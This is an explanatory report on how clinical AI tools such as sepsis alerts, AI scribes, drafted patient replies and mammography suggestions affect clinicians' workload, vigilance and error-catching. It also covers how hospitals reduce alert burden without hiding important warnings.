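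If overloaded teams answered alerts late, some of the apparent benefit of a prompt answer comes from having enough staff. That would make the result harder to use for judging clinicians' load.

TREWS also had advantages that another hospital might not reproduce. Before each launch, educators and members of the development team met the clinicians, explained the system and fitted it to their routine. They set the threshold for each hospital to catch 80% of past cases, and tried the alerts on a small group before switching them on everywhere. The high response rate was due to all of this work as well as the model's accuracy.

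Evidence about what happens to patients remains scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of emergency care, but only three, including one of TREWS, looked beyond accuracy to what happened to patients. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the group without. The trial provides better evidence than TREWS that alerts can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show whether staff found it easy to treat patients faster or took the time from other patients.

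### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in late 2022, and hospitals now train it on data from their own past patients. As of August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits at their four health systems.

The new version performed better at every site. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new one had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff using the new version would have to check roughly half as many patients for each case found. It also depended much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics,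 a lactate test or a culture. In the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site.

Yet the same paper warns of a high alert burden. The table shows how many scores exceeded the threshold for every one followed by sepsis within a given time.

| Health system | Sepsis within 4 hours | Sepsis within 12 hours | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
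|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 69 | 35 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 43 | 21 | 4 |

A vendor could say that the Michigan model gives eight alerts for each correct one, a nurse there could say 69, and both would be right. The vendor's figure includes every patient who developed sepsis before going home, while the nurse's includes only those who developed it in the next few hours of her shift, when she could do something about it. The last column is the relevant one if alerts are used to put patients on a watch list, but the first is closer to the nurse's experience if they interrupt someone to prompt immediate action.

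These counts include repeated scores for the same patient, and a sensible hospital would not send a new alert every 15 minutes. The researchers simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

They also suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could sort the true alerts from the false ones. This may well protect doctors, but it moves the checking to someone else. At five minutes per check, a nurse screening 21 to 35 separate alerts would need roughly two to three hours for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. Whether the hospital's total load rises or falls depends on what the nurse would otherwise be doing, and a study of doctors alone would not count the added checking.

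Doctors also could not stop watching patients who have no alert. A threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases misses the other 40%. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until the results of a basic blood count are back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before then, so the alerts would have caught about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis.

The accuracy figures also warrant caution because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and clinicians were already receiving the alerts. An alert could therefore be counted as correct because it had prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

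### Asking staff about their workload

Alert counts don't measure how demanding staff find the alerts. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a usability evaluation of a model that predicts sepsis in children. The evaluation found higher perceived workload and more alert fatigue instead of the expected reduction.

This is a limited warning. People often find a tool more demanding while they are learning it, and a usability evaluation tests how people get on with a product, so it can't show whether the extra effort would last through a year of ordinary shifts. The effort wasn't necessarily wasted either, because a nurse who thinks harder about sepsis after an alert will report a higher workload but may also treat a child sooner.

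Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, covering 2,885 health professionals, that used tested questionnaires to measure workload or burnout. For decision support, the results were mixed or pointed to a higher workload, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the bottom grade on their scale. This evidence is too weak to show that predictive alerts save clinicians mental effort, or that they generally increase it.

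### A tool that doctors had to open

SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, gave emergency doctors advice when they opened it. A four-week evaluation appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the tool and one without. Experts judged 99 of a sample of 100 outputs clinically appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster with the tool, but that difference could have been due to chance.

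Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift was also associated with 28% lower odds that a doctor would open it (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a doctor opened the tool for half of her patients at the start of a shift, and the odds fell by 28% every hour, she would open it for about 21% of patients after four hours and 7% after eight.

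Yesil attributes the decline to "shift fatigue", which is plausible, but the reported figures measure use and hours worked, not tiredness. Late in a shift, a doctor may be finishing with patients she has already assessed and have fewer new questions to ask. The department may also be more crowded at that hour, which would leave a fresh doctor just as short of time.

Fatigue within a shift is an even weaker explanation for the fall over four weeks. Doctors start each shift rested, and unless shifts grew longer during the study, they were on average no further into a shift in week four than in week one. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases the tool helped with, in which case using it selectively could be good judgement. The second explanation has some support, because the odds that doctors would use the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

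In the SHAKED figures, use did not rise towards the end of a shift, as it should have if busy people always over-relied on automation. Opening another program is slower than carrying on without it, so a tired doctor may not bother.

A tool that clinicians must open themselves doesn't interrupt them the way an alert that blocks the screen does. It can't cause alert fatigue, but it also can't flag a problem they haven't thought to ask about. Hospitals that want software to flag patients everyone has overlooked will have to let it interrupt someone and decide how often.

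### After a correct alert

A false alert may take five minutes to rule out, but a correct one creates more work because someone has to take blood, order scans, give drugs and come back to see whether they helped. A more accurate model reduces the time staff waste on checking false alerts, but not the time they need to care for the patients it finds. Staff will spend more time on that care if the model finds patients the hospital used to miss.

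On a ward, most of this work falls on the same team within hours, but software that searches scans or heart tracings for early disease creates work for other departments over the following months. At an April 2026 conference covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care argued against scanning every patient for a disease when there are no appointments for the patients identified. Before starting a program that reads heart scans, for example, Stanford tries to work out how many more cardiologists it would need.

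Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia said staff there had built software that searched the past year's brain and nerve scans for possible neurological disease, so that they could call patients back. It found a lot that deserved attention, he said, but the team was too small to handle it. Sri Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine, asked how long a patient flagged by such software would wait for a heart ultrasound and then for an appointment. He also doubted that people could oversee all these tools, because people are bad at staying attentive for long periods and "there are not enough humans". These are the opinions of executives on a panel, and none of them gave figures for waiting times or workload.

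A small shortage of test capacity can quickly become a long wait. Suppose a clinic can do 40 heart ultrasounds a week and doctors refer 36 patients. New software then flags ten more patients a week, all of whom need the test. With 46 requests a week, the clinic falls six further behind each week. After 20 weeks, 120 people are waiting, which is three weeks' work. Patients whose doctors referred them in the usual way are in the same queue, so they wait longer too.

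Better accuracy can't fix this, because every flag in the example is already correct and the clinic has only four spare scans a week. Unless it hires staff or buys equipment, the other six flags will help patients only if the clinic scans the most urgent patients first, and someone has to find time to work out who they are.

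## What does it cost to check AI work that is usually right?

Alerts take up clinicians' time because most of them are wrong. Most of the notes and replies that a language model drafts are right, but a doctor still has to read them all to find the few that aren't.

Hospitals can judge an AI decision support tool by the time clinicians spend, the effort they feel or the errors they catch. These measures are easy to confuse, but one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a doctor who signs every AI draft without reading it spends almost no time and feels almost no effort, but catches no errors.

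### Rare errors

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments inspired by wartime radar operators who missed signals. People watched a plain clock face with a single hand that moved in equal steps, and had to press a key when the hand occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Over a two-hour session, they missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour than during it, which is the vigilance decrement in its original sense.

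Unlike Mackworth's subjects, a doctor approving notes sets her own pace, reads instead of waiting, and can take breaks, so his half-hour figure can't be applied to a stack of 20 notes. But like them, she goes through long stretches in which nothing is wrong.

Rare errors are easy to miss even in a short session. After 50 correct drafts, a doctor expects the next one to be correct and is unlikely to stop at a plausible sentence. She also doesn't know how many errors she misses. If 10 of 100 drafts contain an error and she catches three, the tool will seem to be wrong 3% of the time. That gives her a reason to check less, and if she does, she will catch fewer errors and the tool will seem even more accurate. False alerts don't mislead her in this way, because she finds out that an alert is false when she checks it.

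The table shows what might happen as a hypothetical tool improves. A doctor spends three minutes checking each of 1,000 drafts, or 50 hours in all, and catches a smaller share of the errors as errors become rarer.

| Drafts with an error, per 1,000 | Share she catches | Errors she signs | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 38 minutes |
| 50 | 60% | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
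| 20 | 40% | 12 | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 50 hours |

Halving the number of errors from 100 to 50 doesn't help patients in this example, because the doctor misses twice as large a share of them. Later improvements do reduce the number of errors she signs, so a better tool is still worth having. But she now works for more than a week to catch one mistake, which may be worthwhile for a wrong chemotherapy dose but surely isn't for a misspelt street name. The catch rates are made up, and nobody has measured how quickly they fall for clinicians who check AI drafts.

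### Checking between other tasks

In a 2010 review of experiments on automation, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. In a typical experiment, people at a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed many of the system's failures, especially if it had worked steadily until then. People who only had to watch the engines did much better. Experts became complacent too, and practice alone didn't eliminate the problem.

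On a ward, for example, a doctor who has to neglect something will probably neglect the note on her screen, because it already looks finished and nobody else will examine her next patient. The finding also affects how to read studies of AI review, because a volunteer who only has to check drafts works in better conditions than a doctor who checks them between patients.

AHRQ adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Doctors who use an AI scribe may therefore recall less about their patients than those who write their own notes. If so, the scribe weakens the memory that doctors need to check its work. AHRQ also notes the irony that hospitals buy AI tools to relieve clinicians, who may have to review the output less carefully to get that relief.

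### The pooled evidence on workload

The 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed mostly measured the effort that clinicians felt. Thirteen tested AI scribes, three tested decision support and three tested software for reading scans. One tested drafted replies to patients, and one tested an app meant to relieve nurses' burnout. Fifteen of the studies came from the United States.

The team could combine results only for scribes, and each combined result came from just two or three studies. In the table below, most effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much clinicians' scores vary, and a negative number means the result was better with the scribe.

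| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 (−2.16 to −0.42) | Moderate |
| Time pressure | 2 | −1.46 (−2.81 to −0.11) | Low |
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 (−3.64 to 1.07) | Very low |
| Time spent on documentation | 2 | −0.24 (−1.10 to 0.61) | Low |
| Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 3 | −0.35 points (−0.58 to −0.12) | Low |
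| Burnout | 3 | Odds 0.47 times as high (0.25 to 0.86) | Low |

A fall of 1.29 standard deviations is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average clinician with a scribe would report less effort than about 90% of clinicians without one. The burnout result means about 180 fewer clinicians per 1,000 would be burnt out, although the true number could be between 38 and 300.

The interval for mental demand is wide because the team used a cautious method, which makes the interval about 6.5 times as wide as usual when there are only two studies. The ordinary method would have given an interval of −1.65 to −0.93, which clearly favours the scribe. The cautious method is reasonable here because the two studies differed a good deal and a third could easily change the result.

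The review's abstract describes the certainty of the evidence on cognitive workload as moderate, but the detailed ratings support this only for effort. Mental demand, the scale most likely to capture the strain of comparing a draft with one's memory, has the lowest certainty rating. One of the three studies behind the work exhaustion result tested drafted replies to patients' messages rather than scribes.

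Gong and colleagues also estimated how much the effect of scribes on exhaustion and burnout might vary between hospitals. In a new hospital, the odds of burnout with a scribe could plausibly be between 0.06 and 3.82 times the odds without one. Scribes could therefore greatly reduce burnout or greatly increase it. The range is this wide mainly because there are too few studies, so it is weak evidence about scribes themselves.

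Most participants had volunteered to use the tools early, and most studies compared the same clinicians before and after they used them. The largest study enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its burnout figures came from 265 at one centre who answered both surveys. Burnout among them fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in six weeks. Clinicians who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

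Two randomised trials provide better evidence, and both favour scribes. In one, 66 clinicians reported less exhaustion and detachment over 24 weeks. The other, by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Both scribes lowered the doctors' ratings of their workload, but only one significantly reduced documentation time, by 9.5%. According to Gong and colleagues, neither trial measured the accuracy of the notes.

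Other kinds of tools gave less encouraging results. The model for predicting sepsis in children, which staff found more demanding than expected, raised workload scores from 43 to 57. Radiologists in a German hospital used software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans. Their diagnoses improved and their workload ratings did not change significantly, but each case took 23.1 minutes instead of 15.7. However, an Australian decision aid for massive blood transfusions lowered workload scores in simulations from 64.5 with a paper protocol to 57.1.

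Gong and colleagues contradict themselves about another tool, a mobile guide for doctors who treat children. Their table of studies lists a drop in mental demand from 11.8 to 6.34, but in their discussion they say the same study found no reduction in mental workload. They didn't pool these results, so the contradiction doesn't affect their estimates for scribes.

The largest gap is that none of the 21 studies directly measured the effort of checking, excessive trust in the output or the loss of vigilance. One of the reviewers' aims was to learn whether AI lightens clinicians' mental burden or moves it from writing to checking, and they concluded that the evidence can't answer that question.

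### Two studies of the same scribe

A scribe can give clinicians a lot of relief in the short term. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* (Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested a scribe called Abridge with 40 clinicians at the University of Kansas Medical Center. Each clinician picked two similar clinic sessions, used Abridge in one and wrote notes as usual in the other, in random order. After each session they rated their effort, mental demand and time pressure on three of the NASA-TLX scales.

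The three ratings added up to 221 out of 300 without the scribe and 118 with it, a fall of 46.6%. The paper reports 60.7% because it divides the difference by the average of the two scores instead of by the score without the scribe. Mental demand fell about as much as the other two ratings.

Everyone knew which session had the scribe, and each clinician tried it for only one session. One of the researchers was Abridge's chief clinical officer. More important for oversight, nobody counted errors in the notes. Clinicians could have reported a lighter load whether they read every line or signed after a glance, and those who only glanced would probably have reported a lighter load than those who read every line.

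A much larger study, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), tested the same product in 14 emergency departments in Virginia. Clinicians had used the scribe for fewer than one in ten of the 315,242 notes analysed. Average workload scores fell from 72.1 before the launch to 31.9 after it.

Those averages come from very few people. Of the 329 active clinicians in the 14 departments, 25 answered the first survey and 15 answered the second, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 in the second group used the scribe. If the other 151 scribe users had felt no change, the average for all users would have dropped by less than four points instead of 40. That is a very pessimistic assumption, but the survey can't rule it out.

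The records of computer use are more informative. The team compared notes each clinician had written with and without the scribe, and timed the editing after the first draft. The typical editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without it. The median difference for an individual clinician was about ten seconds (0.17 minutes), with a confidence interval from one minute less to a minute and a half more.

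Clinicians spent about as long revising the scribe's drafts as revising their own. The scribe may still have saved time, because the measure left out the time clinicians spent composing or dictating their own first drafts. The timer kept running through pauses of up to a minute, so it should have captured much of the silent reading, but it couldn't distinguish checking facts from tidying prose.

Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, and finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6 hours earlier for those who went home. Notes written with the scribe were half as likely to include text copied from older notes, which can carry old mistakes forward. Patients gave doctors the top rating for listening in 82.0% of visits with the scribe and 76.6% of visits without it. These results would appeal to a busy department, but clinicians chose when to switch the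 scribe on and may have chosen visits with a clear conversation to record.

Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the notes were complete or correct. They suggest that the scribe may shift mental work rather than remove it, and they want future studies to separately measure the burdens of writing, editing and staying vigilant.

### AI that prepares a decision

Some tools give clinicians an assessment before they form their own. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), 131 clinicians in England's National Health Service rated a chatbot that questions patients before their first appointment. The chatbot sends the clinician a report with questionnaire scores, a risk level and the most likely problems. Clinicians reported lower cognitive load when they had this report than when patients arrived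 by other routes. The benefit did not vary with experience, but it was greater for clinicians who assessed more patients each week.

Each clinician rated both kinds of appointment in a single survey, relying on memory of the past month. Patients who refer themselves through a chatbot may also be easier to assess than those whose doctors refer them. Some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the chatbot. Still, the result is plausible. The clinician meets the patient after reading the report and would have asked many of the same questions anyway, so checking the report adds little work.

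In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured workload, accuracy and time in one study of AICare, a system that displays a patient's risk over time, the test results that contributed most to it and a written recommendation. Sixteen specialists in kidney disease or obstetrics assessed patients with and without AICare. The specialists reported a lower workload with it (p = 0.023), with similar accuracy and no significant difference in time.

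Sixteen people are too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. The clinicians also became more confident with AICare (p = 0.018), which is a little worrying when their accuracy didn't improve. A confident doctor is less likely to ask a colleague or order another test.

Senior and junior doctors used AICare differently, which the average did not show. Senior doctors explored the underlying data more, to test the software's reasoning, and took slightly longer than they did without AICare. Junior doctors explored the data less and used the display to organise their own analysis. A hospital that judged AICare by speed might see the senior doctors' checking as a failure to benefit from it.

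*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, another system designed around the reviewer, by researchers at Google. This language-model system interviews a patient by text but gives no personal medical advice. It then writes a structured note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads both alongside the full transcript, and can edit them, approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient directly.

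The team tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors conducted interviews under the same ban on giving advice. Independent doctors judged g-AMIE's interviews and proposed plans to be better. The final decisions after review were also better. The reviewers spent less time than doctors in earlier research had spent on whole consultations.

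That saving partly reflects what the researchers timed, since a reviewer doesn't have to take the history. It also depends on the notes being quick to read, because a long note raises the reviewer's load even if it is entirely accurate. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study didn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the human interviewers, who worked under unfamiliar rules.

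Final decisions can be better even when oversight is worse. Suppose an AI system's plans are right for 90 of 100 patients and the reviewer approves them all unread. Now suppose a junior colleague's plans are right for 70 of 100, and the reviewer corrects half of the 30 mistakes. The AI system's patients end up with 90 correct plans and the colleague's with 85, even though the reviewer checked only the colleague's work. To find out whether the reviewer makes care safer, researchers have to count how many of the AI system's mistakes she corrects.

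### Drafted replies with planted errors

Biro and colleagues made such a count in 2025 for replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes their simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors saw 18 messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have judged the tool a success.

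According to the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts, which gave them 80 chances to catch an error. They missed about 53 but sent only 28 to 36 drafts unedited, so in roughly 17 to 25 cases a doctor changed the draft and left the error in. An edit is poor evidence that someone checked the draft, because a doctor can improve the tone and still overlook a wrong dose.

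The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show that drafts lead to more mistakes than unaided writing. The doctors didn't know these patients and nobody could come to harm, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If rarer errors are harder to catch, doctors might do worse with a tool that seldom fails.

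Real inboxes add work that this simulation left out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of their available drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff could spend time looking at drafts for messages that needed no reply.

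A draft can also need so much rewriting that starting afresh would be quicker. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, comparing AI replies with the real ones. The drafts often missed clinical context. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) quotes Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, as saying that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Comparing texts can indicate how much a doctor would need to rewrite, but not how long the rewriting would take or whether the doctor would notice the problem.

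The favourable evidence on drafted replies is about effort. In the study that Gong and colleagues included, doctors' workload scores fell from 61.3 to 47.3 over five weeks, although they used only about a fifth of the drafts. That relief could be genuine, because a rough draft may spare a tired doctor from having to work out how to begin, even if she changes most of what follows. But the doctors in the simulation also felt relieved, and they missed most of the errors.

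### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Clinicians who read scans can make the same kind of mistake when the software gives a category instead of a paragraph. Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2023, and the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

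| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated about five or six of the 12 images correctly, compared with two or three for the least experienced. Expertise therefore protects patients to some extent, but a hospital that had its most senior radiologist check the AI would still miss many errors of this kind.

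These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. Part of the drop in performance may come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a product, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct ones in a row. The experiment shows how strongly people can follow a machine they trust, but it can't be used to predict how many cancers a hospital's own radiologists will miss.

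*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a study of tissue samples, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall accuracy but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see the improvement but miss those errors.

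More recent studies have examined why readers change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw the software's output and could then revise their answers. They said they changed ratings sometimes because the software's output had shown them something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software, so they may have felt surer without looking at the image again.

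Automation bias is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the software's wrong suggestion. But a trainee might have made the same mistake alone, particularly on a difficult image. If 20% of trainees choose a certain wrong answer unaided and 50% choose it after the software suggests it, the software probably accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

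### Which outcomes the studies measured

The table sets out what researchers found for each outcome. A dash means that the sources discussed here report no measurement.

| Tool | Time spent | Effort felt | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe, Kansas | – | Much lower | – |
| Scribe, emergency departments | Editing time unchanged, notes finished earlier | Much lower, in a tiny survey | – |
| Prostate scan software | About 7 minutes longer per case | No significant change | Diagnosis improved |
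| AICare | No significant change | Lower | Accuracy similar |
| Drafted replies, simulation | – | 80% of doctors said lower | Doctors missed two-thirds of faulty drafts |
| Mammograms with made-up suggestions | – | – | Far more wrong ratings after wrong suggestions |

Clinicians reported the greatest relief from AI scribes, but none of the scribe studies counted the errors clinicians missed. A good scribe may make few errors. In the studies that did count missed errors, researchers had planted them, often in large numbers, so those counts don't show how many errors scribes make. But effort ratings can't show that clinicians are catching whatever errors there are, because checking less also feels like less work.

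The prostate software has the opposite pattern. Radiologists took nearly 50% longer on each case, but their diagnoses improved. The extra time may explain the improvement if they spent it examining suspicious areas more closely, so a manager who judged the software by time alone could miss its benefit.

Clinicians also make mistakes in notes and replies they write themselves. Suppose doctors leave an important error in 6 of every 100 notes they write, and 10 of every 100 drafts by an AI scribe contain one. Doctors who catch half of the scribe's errors will sign 5 faulty notes per 100, slightly fewer than when they wrote their own, and save time. If they catch only a fifth, as they might on a busy afternoon, they will sign 8. Their workload scores could be equally low in both cases.

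## What reduces the load without hiding alerts that matter?

Hospitals try to protect clinicians' attention by removing alerts, letting fewer of them interrupt, delaying them or having software sort them. Any of these can hide a needed warning. To find out whether that has happened, a hospital has to count missed events, such as a patient who got worse unnoticed or a cancer overlooked in screening, but many studies of these remedies count only the alerts.

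### Retiring alerts

To reduce alerts, staff list every alert in the record system and check how often each one fires and how clinicians respond. They then keep it, narrow its rule or switch it off. *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) describes such a review at Valley Children's in California. Clinicians there had been spending more than 140 hours a month on alerts, many of which contained information they already had. The hospital cut the number of alerts by about half over two years.

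If 1,000 clinicians shared those 140 hours, each would lose only about eight minutes a month. The interrupted work and the loss of trust probably did more harm than the lost time. The hospital's head of informatics said that people "just tune them out" when alerts go off constantly.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a similar programme called Clickbusters. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff reviewed 84 alerts in detail and that the hospital's weekly alert total fell by more than 70,000, or about 15%.

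Neither hospital's count shows whether anyone needed the retired alerts. The main risk is choosing which alerts to retire by override rate alone. Suppose two alerts each fire 1,000 times a month, and clinicians override both 99% of the time. The ten times clinicians accept the first alert, a patient gets a flu vaccine. The ten times they accept the second, a patient avoids a tenfold overdose. Retiring either alert would save the same number of clicks, but retiring the second could let those overdoses through. A hospital can reduce this risk by running a retired rule silently for a few months while a pharmacist checks what happened to the patients it would have flagged.

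Two projects on nurses' alarms measured how staff responded as well as how many alarms they heard. Researchers at The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center recorded alarms and response times at three hospitals for 14 months before a set of changes and 25 months after. Alarms fell by 20% to 38%. The "code blue" alarm, which calls for help with a cardiac arrest, also sounded for a shorter time at all three hospitals. The researchers think this happened because nurses could pick it out more easily, although other things may have changed in more than three years.

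The other project, in children's care, set off simulated critical alarms and timed the response. According to its final report (AHRQ, 2024), nurses responded faster after the number of alarm notifications fell, and they less often reported having to delay a response. Simulated alarms let a hospital measure response times sooner than it could by waiting for real emergencies, which are rare, though staff will tolerate only so many simulations.

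### Interrupting only for the gravest alerts

A hospital can make an alert less intrusive instead of removing it. In a typical scheme, the system blocks orders for the most dangerous drug combinations. For serious ones it shows a pop-up that the doctor can override, and for minor ones it shows a line of text.

In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two American hospitals that used the same drug-interaction rules, only one of which ranked its alerts by severity. Doctors accepted 29% of interaction alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital with ranked alerts blocked those orders, so the 100% rate doesn't show that doctors were paying more attention.

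Blocking an order can also cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert prevented the combination much more effectively than the usual precautions. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the two drugs. Those delays would count as successes if the alert were judged by how often clinicians accepted it.

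The Seoul hospital with the unobtrusive drug alerts colors each message red, orange or blue by seriousness, and the message disappears once the doctor changes the order as advised. Even so, the override rate rose by about five percentage points on average after the first year. Cha and colleagues found that the rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. They did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so it is unknown whether doctors had started to overlook the red messages.

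A severity ranking can also be wrong. Boston Medical Center found that heart-monitor alarms labelled "warning" often came before life-threatening changes in heart rhythm (Medical Xpress, 2014). In a pilot, the hospital raised these alarms to "crisis", which requires nurses to act immediately, and let nurses adjust settings that did not indicate a crisis. If it had silenced everything below "crisis" without checking, it would have lost useful alarms.

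### Sending alerts to someone else

Hospitals can also spare ward staff by sending alerts to people whose job is to answer them. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, uses Epic's Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. A high score now automatically calls the rapid response team, which treats ward patients in sudden decline. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% fall in mortality. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the same result as an association and adds that the team was called out more often.

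St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania, uses the same index. When a patient's score rises above 60, an alert goes to a remote centre where a nurse watches three screens covering all the patients. Some alerts go straight to the ward or the rapid response team. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026), the network reports a 34% fall in cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024 and says the approach contributed to it. Other improvements in care over the same two years could explain part of the fall.

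Results were less encouraging in a randomised trial of an older warning system, described in the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*. Bailey and colleagues sent real-time alerts about patients at one American hospital to the nurse manager. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would later die or need intensive care, but sending them made no difference to either outcome. The newer schemes may appear to do better because they alert a rapid response team, which can start treatment, whereas a nurse manager usually has to persuade someone else to act. But the software, hospitals and decade also differ, and only Bailey's study was randomised.

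*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, argues that the benefit may depend on the whole chain from measurement to treatment, not only on the software's accuracy.

These studies looked at deaths, cardiac arrests or transfers, which would include patients whose alerts went unanswered, but they left out the load on whoever receives the alerts. Five extra calls a day that each occupy a three-person team for 20 minutes would take five hours of staff time.

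### Waiting before an alarm sounds

Many bedside alarms sound for readings that return to normal within seconds. A child's oxygen reading dips when she cries or pulls at the sensor, then recovers before a nurse reaches the bed. The monitor can delay the alarm and sound it only if the reading stays low.

Doctors at Stanford's children's hospital programmed monitors to wait longer before sounding an alarm for small dips in oxygen level than for large ones. The conference poster *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022) lists the delays. Staff choose settings to suit each child's usual oxygen level, because some heart conditions keep it low.

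| Oxygen saturation | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
| Below 60% | None |

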